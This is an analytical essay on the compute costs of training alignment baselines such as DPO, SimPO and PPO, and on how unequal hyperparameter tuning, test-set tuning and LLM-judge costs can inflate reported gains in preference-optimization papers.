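Many of the baselines that search and recommendation researchers neglected cost almost nothing to run. Alignment researchers have a better excuse, because each of their baselines is a language model with billions of parameters that they have to train again for every setting they want to try. How good the excuse is depends on how much that training costs and how much computing power they have.

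### The training bill

The cost of training every method in a comparison is a product:

**Training cost = methods × settings per method × seeds × GPU-hours per run × price per GPU-hour**

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports training times for models of seven and eight billion parameters. One pass of DPO-style training over some tens of thousands of answer pairs took six to eight hours on four Nvidia A100 GPUs. An ordinary DPO run on UltraFeedback uses roughly that much data, so a reasonable estimate for one run is seven hours on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours.

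*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024) puts the cost of reserving an eight-A100 machine from Amazon for five years at about $650,000 in 2024 prices, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. Buying the same machine cost less than $200,000, or under $0.60 per GPU-hour if it ran nonstop for five years, excluding electricity and staff.

Suppose a group compares its new method with seven baselines, and all eight methods learn from a fixed set of answer pairs:

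| What the group does for each of the eight methods | Training runs | GPU-hours | Rental cost (US dollars) | Days on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at default settings | 8 | 224 | 400 | 2 |
| Twelve settings, one seed | 96 | 2,688 | 5,000 | 28 |
| Twelve settings, then two more seeds for the best one | 112 | 3,136 | 5,800 | 33 |
| Twelve settings with three seeds each | 288 | 8,064 | 14,900 | 84 |

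A careful group would plausibly choose the plan with 112 runs, which takes fourteen times as much compute as running everything once. Repeating that plan on four model setups, as Meng and colleagues did for SimPO, would take about 12,500 GPU-hours, or 131 days on four GPUs. But most of that compute goes to covering several methods and models. Trying twelve settings of DPO alone, on one model, takes 336 GPU-hours, which is three and a half days on four GPUs and costs about 620 dollars.

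The estimate is probably low. Tsai and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights and needs less memory than training all the weights. The estimate also excludes crashed runs, fees for LLM judges, and the time spent getting another group's code to work.

### Why PPO and online methods cost more

PPO keeps more models in memory than DPO. DPO trains one model and uses one frozen copy of it. PPO needs both, plus a reward model and usually a value model (or critic), which it trains alongside the main model to predict the reward for a whole answer from a partial one.

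A frozen model with eight billion parameters takes 16 GB of memory at two bytes per parameter. Training it with a standard optimizer takes about 128 GB, because each parameter also needs a gradient, a more precise copy of itself and two running averages. DPO trains one model and keeps another frozen, so it needs about 144 GB. PPO trains two and keeps two frozen, so it needs about 288 GB if all four are the same size. LoRA would reduce both totals and the gap between them. A smaller value model would also reduce the gap by lowering PPO's total.

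Generating new text also makes training more expensive. DPO trains on existing answers, and a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. A model that writes its own answers has to produce them one token at a time. PPO requires this throughout training, as do online methods, which keep collecting new answers from the model as it changes.

Direct Nash Optimization, the method that Tsai and colleagues studied, works in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote about 107,000 answers, which took three to four hours on four A100s, and training took another six to eight hours. All three rounds took 108 to 144 GPU-hours, about four and a half times as many as a single DPO run. Adding one such method to the example above, with the same twelve settings and two extra seeds, would increase the total by more than half. Each run also made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

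PPO also has more settings to search. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) lists the settings of several safety-training methods side by side. The method that uses PPO has four entries for the value model alone, including a separate learning rate. Trying three values for each of two additional settings would make a search nine times as large.

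### What academic groups have

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and got 50 replies, mostly from PhD students, across 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing cluster at three out of five or lower. One described waits of up to two or three days for a free GPU, and another said waits were much longer near deadlines. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for renting computers.

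A typical respondent could therefore run all eight methods once in a little over two days. The 112-run plan would take 33 days, which only better-equipped respondents could manage. Renting the GPUs would cost 5,800 dollars, which is small compared with a researcher's salary, but most respondents had no rental budget.

Fifty volunteers who answered a call on Twitter and Slack are a weak sample, but two larger studies point to similar hardware. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,889 accepted papers on large pretrained models from 2022 to 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. In its survey of 229 first authors, the median project lasted 123 days, so the 112-run plan would occupy four GPUs for more than a quarter of a typical project.

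Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, extracted GPU details from language-processing papers published between 2020 and 2025. Among the 2025 papers that gave a count, 36% used one or two GPUs, 52% used three to eight, and 12% used nine or more. The median paper's hardware in 2025 had a theoretical peak speed of 1,248 trillion operations per second, equal to four A100s, up from 91 trillion in 2020. Academic computing has improved a great deal, mostly because of newer chips, so a training run that looked impossible in 2020 may now be feasible, if inconvenient.

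American researchers can also apply for time on shared national computers. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) describes ACCESS, a federal program that approves small requests quickly and sends large ones through competitive review. Researchers at the country's most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on these machines between 2014 and 2023. A small request might well cover a DPO search, but groups at smaller institutions seem to use these machines less.

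### Which baselines four papers ran

Four recent papers illustrate how differently researchers handle their baselines. They are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how common each practice is.

*FocalPO* (Liu, Yu et al., 2025) changed the DPO loss so that training concentrates on pairs the model already ranks correctly. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen et al., 2025) trained a model with DPO or SimPO, then restarted from the original model and used the trained one as DPO's frozen reference. Du and colleagues adapted DPO to make models helpful while limiting harmful answers. Tsai and colleagues reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, which other researchers had introduced in 2024.

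| Paper | Baselines besides the starting model | Settings tried | Seeds | PPO or online baselines | Where the baselines came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | DPO, SimPO, KTO, ORPO | Llama: four learning rates; Mistral: published settings | Not stated | None | Released models for SimPO, KTO and ORPO |
| Pan and colleagues | DPO, SimPO | Per model: 15 for DPO, 20 for SimPO, about 15 for each of two Pre-DPO versions | Not stated | None | Own training |
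| Du and colleagues | DPO on harm data, SafeDPO, PeCAN, SACPO, P-SACPO, Beaver-v3 | SafeDPO and PeCAN: published settings; new method: four values of its main setting | Not stated | PPO (Beaver-v3) | Released models for Beaver-v3, SACPO and P-SACPO; released code for SafeDPO and PeCAN |
| Tsai and colleagues | SFT, offline DPO, online DPO, SPPO, two restricted versions of the main method | Two learning rates for every method | One | Online DPO, SPPO | Own training |

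Pan and colleagues did by far the most tuning. For DPO, they tried seven values of β, then four learning rates with each of the two best values. They ran similar searches for SimPO and both versions of the new method. Across four models, this comes to about 260 training runs, more than half of them for baselines. The models had three or seven billion parameters, so many of the runs took less than 28 GPU-hours. Even so, this largely academic team did more than twice as many runs as the 112-run plan requires.

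Liu and colleagues write that they searched four learning rates for each algorithm on Llama and reported the best result. But their appendix links to released models for SimPO, KTO and ORPO, so the search can have covered only DPO and their new method, FocalPO, unless they are counting tuning done by the released models' creators. Their table gives SimPO a length-controlled win rate of 53.7%, the same figure Meng and colleagues had published. FocalPO scores 54.7%, one point higher.

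Using a released model as a baseline is often sensible because it needs no further training and its creators had good reason to tune it well. But the comparison then depends on their choice of data and starting model. The three models Liu and colleagues used for the Mistral comparison came from different groups, so differences in their scores may reflect more than the methods.

### Two baselines that ended below the starting model

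Direct Nash Optimization treats alignment as a game between two models, in which a model wins when a judge prefers its answer. The ideal result is a model that no other model beats more than half the time. The practical version is close to repeated DPO. In each round, the model writes five answers to every prompt and GPT-4o writes a sixth. GPT-4o then rates all six from 0 to 6, and the model is trained with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings differ enough.

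Tsai and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and compared the result with their own versions of older methods. They measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, with GPT-4o also acting as the judge:

| Model | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Direct Nash Optimization, third round | 45.3 |
| Offline DPO | 37.0 |
| SFT, three epochs | 33.7 |
| Starting model | 31.7 |
| SPPO | 31.3 |
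| Online DPO | 29.9 |

Like Direct Nash Optimization, SPPO and online DPO learn from answers that the model writes during training, so they are natural baselines for it. In this comparison, both scored below the model they started from, although SPPO's 0.4-point deficit could be chance. Neither shows any sign of having improved the model, so a less careful team could have reported a misleading gain of 15.4 points over online DPO.

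Tsai and colleagues instead disclose that they tried only two learning rates for these two methods, and they draw no conclusions about them. Every method in the study got the same search, but that does not help much if a method needs settings outside it. The two learning rates differed by a factor of ten, and the choice between them changed win rates by 5 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Lanchantin and colleagues in which online training did far better than offline training. That makes a problem with settings or code more likely than a flaw in online DPO itself.

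The comparison with offline DPO is more informative, but the 8.3-point lead still reflects several differences. Offline DPO was trained on UltraFeedback's stored answers, many of them from older and weaker models, while Direct Nash Optimization was trained on fresh answers and GPT-4o's. When Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's answers from the training data, the win rate fell to 37.0%, the same as offline DPO's. The two runs differ in other ways too, so this is not a controlled test, but it suggests that much of the lead came from GPT-4o's answers rather than the game-based method. Tsai and colleagues themselves identify plain DPO trained on the first-round pairs as the missing experiment.

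They also fixed β at 0.1, but Pan and colleagues' searches found the best value for DPO to be between 0.005 and 0.05 on all four models. The models and training procedures differ, but offline DPO may well have had room to improve.

Tsai and colleagues list the absence of SimPO among the study's limitations. This matters because their trained model, with eight billion parameters, scored above the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family. As they point out, SimPO had already done the same with the previous generation of Llama models, so the result isn't unique to Direct Nash Optimization.

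Limited compute can hardly explain the omission. SimPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so a search over twelve settings would have taken about 336 GPU-hours, roughly as much as three full runs of Direct Nash Optimization. The study reports nineteen three-round runs of that method and its variants. This was a reasonable use of compute for studying how one method works, but it left mostly unanswered whether the method beats its competitors.

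### Losing to a more expensive model

Du and colleagues wanted to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping the average harmfulness of its answers below a limit. Safe RLHF, an established approach, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then uses PPO to train the language model against both. The new method, primal-dual DPO, trains two models instead of three. It trains the first with DPO on helpfulness preferences, then trains the second on harm preferences with a modified DPO loss that gets its information about helpfulness from the first model.

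They compared the result with Beaver-v3, a released model trained with Safe RLHF, and with five DPO-based alternatives. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, the new method had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. On the test set of PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the new method's training data, Beaver-v3 was better. The answers were scored by models from the Safe RLHF project, which might have biased the scores toward Beaver-v3, but it also won when GPT-4 was the judge.

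Du and colleagues openly report that Beaver-v3 did better than their method on one of the two test sets. In their method's defense, they note that Beaver-v3 required eight 80 GB GPUs, while almost all of their own experiments ran on a single 96 GB one. They add that their method comes with mathematical guarantees, which Beaver-v3 lacks. In the abstract, they mention the memory savings and call the method's performance state of the art, but omit Beaver-v3's better result.

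The cost argument holds against Beaver-v3 but not against P-SACPO, a DPO-based alternative that also trains only two models and did about as well on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set. A more elaborate version of the new method clearly beat P-SACPO, but it used four GPUs for just under an hour and relied on a harm-scoring model that the Safe RLHF project had already trained, which the count of two models does not include.

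### Better, or better at equal cost

"Better at equal compute" is a legitimate claim, and often a more useful one than "better". Let S(C) be the average score a method reaches with total compute C, including the search for settings. The new method is better at equal compute if its S(C) is higher than the baseline's at some stated C. It is better without qualification only if its S(C) is higher at every budget a user might reasonably choose. A method that needs little compute can score above the baseline on one GPU but below it on eight, as may be the case with primal-dual DPO and Safe RLHF.

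Which claim matters depends on the reader. A student with one GPU can't run Safe RLHF, but a company that trains a model once and serves it to millions of people would probably pay for the better model.

A claim that two methods use equal resources needs its own evidence. Counting models or gigabytes, as Du and colleagues do, shows that a method fits on smaller hardware, but not how long it takes or how many attempts it needs. Pan and colleagues ran a more direct test. Their method, Pre-DPO, trains twice, so they also gave DPO a second pass over the data. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DPO scored 36.3% after one pass and 35.2% after two, while Pre-DPO reached 39.3%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. However, the test equalizes only the final runs. Pre-DPO builds on a DPO model already tuned by a search over 15 settings, and then gets its own search.

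A paper that leaves out PPO because it takes too much compute can still support a claim about methods that need little compute. The claim becomes misleading when the abstract omits that qualification, or when a later paper cites the result as if the method had beaten every alternative.

### Budget against incentive

If limited budgets were the main cause of weak baselines, papers would leave out the expensive methods but run the cheap ones carefully. A wish to show a large gain would instead lead them to neglect strong baselines regardless of cost.

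Neither a tight budget nor a wish to look good fully explains the choice of baselines in the four papers. Liu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues ran no PPO or online methods, as a tight budget would predict, and Liu and colleagues also cite limited compute as the reason they didn't tune their own new setting. Du and colleagues included a strong PPO model that beat theirs, which is hard to explain by a wish to look good. That model was free to download, which seems to be why they included it. The Direct Nash Optimization study left out SimPO, although running it would have been cheap.

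A group with four GPUs may be unable to search settings for eight methods or to run PPO at all. But three and a half days is enough to tune the strongest low-compute baseline, and a group that trained its own method dozens of times could have spared that time. When a paper compares a well-tuned new method with DPO at default settings, habit and priorities are more likely causes than a limited budget.

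Researchers also appear to gain little recognition from spending more on computing. Chen and colleagues found that papers with ten times the reported GPU capability ranked only about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. This is weak evidence, because hardware is a crude measure of effort on baselines.

Better disclosure would help readers somewhat. Only 16.5% of the papers that Hao and colleagues examined stated how many GPUs they had used. That figure comes from automated extraction, which missed about a third of the GPU counts that people found in a test sample, so the true share is probably nearer a quarter. Reporting has since improved. Chen and colleagues found that 49% of language-processing papers in 2025 gave both the type and the number of GPUs.

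Even when a paper states how many GPUs were used, the number can be misleading. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their first authors' accounts. In 46% of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and in 15% they had used fewer. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper or had reported only the setup behind most of the results. A GPU count also does not show how the authors divided computing time between the new method and the baselines.

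A list of the settings tried for each method is more useful. It lets readers of Tsai and colleagues disregard the SPPO and online DPO scores, and it takes only a few lines to report. But it relies on the authors' memory and honesty about abandoned runs, and only further training runs can show what a neglected baseline would have scored.

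## Unequal tuning and the best of several tries

A researcher who tries more settings for a new method than for its baselines will usually report a larger gain, even if the new method is no better. To see how large this effect can be, suppose each setting's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the researcher tries n settings and reports the best score.

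### Why the best score rises with the number of tries

The highest of n draws is below a value x only if all n draws are below it. For a standard normal distribution this has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. Averaging over the resulting distribution gives the expected best score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \mu + \sigma a_n, \qquad a_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

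Here φ is the bell curve itself. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version of this integral, which a computer can evaluate numerically. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates a_n as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which a pocket calculator can handle. For 12 tries this gives 1.63, which agrees with the 1.629 in the University of Washington's *Expected values of normal order statistics*.

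| Settings tried | Factor a_n | Expected lead over the average setting if σ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 4.9 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.7 |

Going from one try to 12 adds 4.9 points, but the next 36 tries add only 1.8. If the new method gets 48 tries, a baseline run once, at a default no better than average, is therefore at a much larger disadvantage than a baseline that gets 12.

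### SimPO's search grid

Meng and colleagues list the hyperparameter values they tried for each method. For SimPO they tried two values of β, six of the target margin γ and four learning rates, which makes 48 combinations. For DPO they tried three values of β and the same four learning rates, which makes 12. With a σ of 3 points, the larger grid would give SimPO an expected advantage of 3 × (2.23 − 1.63), or 1.8 points, even if it were no better than DPO. SimPO's lead over DPO in length-controlled win rate was between 3.8 and 6.4 points in the four model setups, so the extra tries could account for between a quarter and a half of that lead.

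Other methods in the same comparison give some idea of whether they did:

| Method | Settings in the grid | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 64 | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |
| R-DPO | 48 | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 48 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SLiC-HF had the largest grid but scored lower than DPO in every comparison. R-DPO, which is DPO with a length penalty, had as many settings as SimPO but scored 3.6 to 4.8 points lower. R-DPO's grid was also four times as large as DPO's, yet its average lead over DPO was only 0.75 points. So the unequal grids probably explain a modest part of SimPO's lead, and less than the formula suggests.

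SimPO still beat DPO in the ablation where Meng and colleagues set γ to zero, which leaves only eight settings in SimPO's grid. It scored 16.8 on Mistral-Base and 30.9 on Mistral-Instruct, ahead of DPO by 1.7 and 4.1 points. The margin added another 4.7 points on Mistral-Base and 1.2 on Mistral-Instruct, but we can't tell from these figures how much of that gain came from having a margin and how much from choosing among six margins.

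It is also unclear how many settings Meng and colleagues ran. They write that they tuned every method thoroughly, but do not say that they trained every combination. Full grids for all nine methods would take 244 runs per model setup, or 976 in total. The best SimPO settings all lie on the grid, and each of the four learning rates was best in one setup, so they do seem to have searched over learning rates.

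Some exploration falls outside the grids. The β of 10 that worked well on Llama-3-Instruct is in neither SimPO's grid nor DPO's. SimPO's two values of β, 2.0 and 2.5, are close together, while DPO's range from 0.01 to 0.1, so someone presumably found out beforehand that good values for SimPO lie around 2. The figure of 48 may therefore be too high for the final search and too low for the whole project.

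### Where the model breaks down

A margin of 1.4 will usually score much like a margin of 1.6, so a grid of 48 neighboring settings behaves like fewer than 48 independent draws.

The scores are also unlikely to be normally distributed. A bad learning rate can ruin a model, while good settings tend to score just below the best the method can reach. σ then mostly measures how bad the failures are, and the formula overstates the gain from extra tries. Changing the learning rate alone moved SimPO's win rate by 15 points on one model, but such a range doesn't show how much more the best score could improve.

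The formula's estimate can also be too low. The formula assumes that settings are chosen blindly, but people look at each result before choosing the next setting, and a method's inventors know from experience where to start. It also assumes that both methods have the same average and spread, which nobody can check from a table of best scores. The 1.8 points are therefore only a rough estimate of the size of the problem, too imprecise to subtract from SimPO's lead.

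### Better settings and lucky runs

A setting can win because it is better or because its run was lucky. Suppose each score is μ + s + e, where s is the setting's real effect and e is noise from the seed, the prompts and the judge. If both are normal, with standard deviations σ_s and σ_e, the share of the winner's lead that survives a fresh run is on average

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

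If the real spread between settings is 2.6 points and the noise is 1.5 points, the combined σ is 3, and real differences account for 75% of the variance. The best of 48 settings then leads the average by 6.7 points when first measured, but by about 5.0 when retrained and rescored. Its advantage over the best result from a method with 12 tries shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.35.

Anyone who copies the winning setting can expect the surviving 1.35 points. But those points are not evidence for the method, because the baseline could have gained about as much from 48 tries of its own. In the accounting identity, they count as extra tuning, and the other 0.45 points count as chance. If a gain holds up over five new seeds, luck is an unlikely explanation, but unequal tuning is as likely as before.

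### How much DPO's settings matter

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026), Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues measured how sensitive DPO is to its learning rate and β. They used five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. After SFT, they trained each model with DPO at 10 to 18 settings, on about 259,000 answer pairs from the Dolci dataset. They scored the results with LLM judges on four chat benchmarks and automatically on seven others, which covered tasks such as school mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

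One of the chat scores is an Elo rating, in which a lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). At four billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would beat the worst in 84.5% of comparisons. DPO improved on the SFT model by 176 points, which means a win rate of 73.3%. The worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO. If the 176 points refer to the best setting, as seems likely, the worst one scored about 119 points below the SFT model.

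The 295-point range comes from 16 settings, none of them extreme, in which the learning rate and β each varied by a factor of eight. If the 16 scores were draws from a normal distribution, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 84 points, and the average setting would trail the best by almost 150. A team that ran DPO once, at a setting picked at random from this grid, could easily conclude that DPO hardly improves on SFT.

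Borrowing settings from elsewhere is risky. Mahadik and colleagues compared the same nine settings at every model size, using the average over all 11 benchmarks. They scored borrowed settings by regret, which is 0 for the best setting in the comparison and 1 for the worst. The same setting was best for the 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models. At four billion parameters, its regret was 0.997, almost as bad as the worst of the nine. At eight billion its regret was only 0.287, so similarity in size didn't predict how well the setting would transfer.

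Changing the preference data did similar damage. They repeated the nine settings with UltraFeedback and moved each dataset's winner to the other:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Regret of Dolci's best setting on UltraFeedback | Regret of UltraFeedback's best setting on Dolci |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

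For the two largest models, the best setting on one dataset was the worst on the other. Two datasets are too few to show how common such reversals are. Several of the best settings were also at the edge of the grid, so better ones may lie outside it. Still, when a paper runs a baseline at its published settings on a new model or new data, those settings may be close to the worst choice.

Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on held-out answer pairs requires no judge, but it worked badly. Its average regret was 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the others, and on the smallest model it chose the worst setting for chat. One problem is that β is part of the DPO loss, so losses at different values of β aren't directly comparable. But comparing only settings with the same β didn't reliably help. In earlier runs with a different SFT procedure, choosing the lowest loss did better on the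 automatically scored benchmarks, with a regret of 0.16, but still did poorly on chat, with a regret of 0.39.

Two methods can therefore get the same number of tries but unequal tuning. If a team tunes its own method on win rate and the baseline on loss, the baseline benefits much less from its tries. The choice of benchmark also affects which settings look best. For Qwen3 8B, the best learning rate on the chat benchmarks was ten times lower than on the automatically scored ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, three of the chat benchmarks ranked the nine settings almost identically, but their rankings correlated weakly and negatively with the ranking from length-controlled AlpacaEval (−0.17 to −0.42).

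Mahadik and colleagues trained each setting with a single seed, so some unknown part of the 295 points is noise rather than the effect of better settings. They also tested only DPO, and newer methods could be more or less sensitive to settings. But they found that searches could use less compute, because after about 30% of training the ranking of settings already correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. At four billion parameters, the best setting at that point was also the best at the end.

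### Plotting scores against tries

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers publish a curve instead of one best score. For each number of tries n, the curve gives the expected score of the best setting on validation data. Drawing it takes no extra training, because the runs from the search already contain the information. With B scores sorted from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B, the estimate is

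$$\hat{\theta}_n = \sum_{j=1}^{B} v_j\left[\left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^{n}\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that v_j is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the list. Suppose four tries scored 10, 14, 17 and 18. The curve starts at their average, 14.75, and rises to 16.4 for two tries and 17.5 for four. A reader can then compare two methods at any number of tries that both curves cover, even if one method was tried more times.

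Which method wins can depend on the number of tries. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for a simple logistic regression and a neural network on rating the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten tries, and the neural network did with more. They also reran four models from an earlier paper on textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. That paper's new model needed about 20 tries to reach its published score in expectation, while the simplest baseline needed two. With more tries, every model clearly beat its published score, and the models' ranking changed with the number of tries.

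They concluded from this that if a method with a small search beats one with a large search, the result stands, because more tuning would only help the winner. If the method with the large search wins, either the method or the search could be responsible. Based on the published grids, SimPO's wins over SLiC-HF and R-DPO stand under this rule, but its win over DPO could be due to either the method or its larger search.

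The formula draws scores with replacement, so it can pick the same run twice, which makes the estimate too low on average. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved this and proposed averaging the maximum over every group of n different runs. In the example above, that gives 17.0 for two tries instead of 16.4. In one of their simulations with 25 runs, the original formula on average ranked the worse of two text classifiers higher at 20 tries or more. They also found that 95% confidence intervals from a common resampling method contained the true value only about 70% of the time at 20 tries. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, later derived bands that cover the whole curve with exactly the stated confidence, and warned that curves without them can contradict one another when there are few runs.

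Alignment researchers usually do few runs. A curve from 12 runs ends at 12 and is uncertain well before that. The calculation also assumes that settings are drawn at random, while alignment researchers mostly use grids or search in stages, as Pan and colleagues did when they tuned β before the learning rate. Comparing methods at the same number of runs also doesn't guarantee that they received equal effort. Dodge and colleagues concede that researchers may know from years of experience which range to search for a familiar method, and that one try can take far more resources for one method than for another.

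Even so, the curve gives far more information than most papers do. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of tries and 8% the ranges searched.

### Tuning on the test set

The textbook method is to choose settings on validation data and use the test data only once, for the final score. This is hard to do with the popular chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, because each is a single set of prompts with no part reserved for tuning. Anyone who picks the setting with the best AlpacaEval score and then reports that score has tuned on the test set.

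Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much this inflates results. They trained 36,000 models on two image datasets and three language tasks. In each trial they trained one architecture at 30 random settings, then picked the best model by validation score and, separately, by test score. The inflation is the difference between the two picks' test scores. They ran 30 such trials for each of eight architectures per dataset.

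Every architecture showed some inflation, but it was mostly small. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average was 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, about half the normal variation between runs. On the language tasks it ranged from 0.2 to 2.8 points, usually a little less than the variation between runs. Both rules picked the same setting, and so produced no inflation, in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 trials but in only 13% to 26% of the trials on the language tasks, which have smaller test sets. When Fregonara and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 winners on 2,000 newly collected images, the advantage could no longer be distinguished from noise, as one would expect if it came from luck.

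They also found that tuning every architecture on the test set barely changed the rankings. The order stayed the same on three datasets, and on each of the other two, one pair of adjacent architectures with nearly equal results swapped places. They conclude that the practice is fairly harmless if everyone does it, and that researchers should admit to it.

That reassurance depends on tuning the models the same way. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the top two models scored 86.2% and 86.0% when both were tuned on validation data. Tuning only the runner-up on the test set would have raised its score to 87.1% and put it first. Scoring a new method 48 times on AlpacaEval and a baseline once is much closer to this case than to equal tuning. AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and Arena-Hard's 500 are also closer in size to the small language test sets than to CIFAR-10. The study covered only classification and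 random search, and Fregonara and colleagues expect that a search guided by earlier results could inflate scores more.

### Methods that need less tuning

One objection to equal tuning budgets is that they hide a real advantage. If a new method works well at its first setting and the baseline needs 50 tries, users with little compute will be better off with the new method. Mahadik and colleagues' results suggest that this advantage is valuable, since a DPO user may have to tune again for every new model and dataset.

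Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, built a method around this argument. Its loss has neither β nor a margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -\exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}\right) + \exp\!\left(\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)$$

Each exponential in SimPER's loss is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities for an answer's tokens, so training raises this mean for the better answer and lowers it for the worse one. SimPER still needs a learning rate. Xiao and colleagues show that SimPO's MT-Bench score is sensitive to γ and that the best γ differs between models. They report that SimPER beats earlier methods by up to 5.7 points on AlpacaEval 2.

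Ease of tuning is a fair thing to claim, but it is a claim about small budgets. Suppose a steady method averages 20 points with a σ of 1, and a sensitive one averages 17 with a σ of 3:

| Tries for each method | Steady method | Sensitive method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 21.0 | 20.1 |
| 12 | 21.6 | 21.9 |
| 48 | 22.2 | 23.7 |

The steady method wins by 3 points when each method gets one try, but it loses from about ten tries on. Both results are correct, but a paper that reports only the first would mislead anyone able to do a dozen runs. To support the claim, researchers need to compare the methods at one or a few tries, on several models, and report the baseline's score after a proper search.

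The objection doesn't justify giving the new method a longer search. If ease of tuning is a merit, it favors DPO over SimPO, which has one more setting to tune. A method with nothing left to tune may also score well on the first try partly because its inventors tried many versions of the loss on the same benchmarks before choosing one. Those trials would raise the published score just as a search over β would, but they wouldn't appear in a list of hyperparameters.

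## What LLM judges cost, and how cheap judging distorts a win rate

Mahadik and colleagues found that the loss on held-out answer pairs poorly predicts which DPO setting will do best in chat. A team that tunes on win rate instead has to pay for a language model to judge every candidate. Judging one model costs little, but a search involves judging many, and several papers report saving money by judging fewer models or prompts, or by using a cheaper judge.

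### The bill for one model and for a search

LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard, reported that judging one model costs $25 on Arena-Hard and $10 each on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. That is about 2.5 cents per verdict on Arena-Hard and 1.2 cents on AlpacaEval 2. Arena-Hard costs more mainly because its judge writes out its own solution, while AlpacaEval 2's judge outputs little more than a single token.

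A rough token count is enough to check AlpacaEval's $10 figure. EvalScope's *alpaca eval*, a testing toolkit's documentation, gives the average instruction length as 165 characters, and GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers average about 2,050 characters. If the new model's answers are the same length and the judge's own instructions take 300 tokens, one comparison takes nearly 1,400 tokens and all 805 take 1.1 million. A $10 fee is then about $9 per million tokens.

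LLM judges now vary widely in price. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a cost survey connected with the EvalEval Coalition, lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.10 and $0.40. At those prices, AlpacaEval would cost about $16.50 with Opus and 11 cents with Gemini. Arena-Hard would cost roughly $52 with Opus and 31 cents with Gemini, if the judge reads 1,500 tokens and writes 400 for each verdict.

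Both benchmarks use gpt-4-1106-preview, an early GPT-4 Turbo, as their default judge. OpenAI shut it off on 26 March 2026, according to *Deprecation notice*, a thread on the company's developer forum. Anyone who tests a new model now has to choose another judge and can't extend the old results tables.

The next table uses LMSYS's fees for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard together, $35 per model, and the training plans priced earlier for a comparison of eight methods:

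| Plan for each of the eight methods | Training runs | Training (rental, US dollars) | Judging every run | Judging only the final models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run at default settings | 8 | 400 | 280 | 280 |
| Twelve settings, one seed | 96 | 5,000 | 3,360 | 280 |
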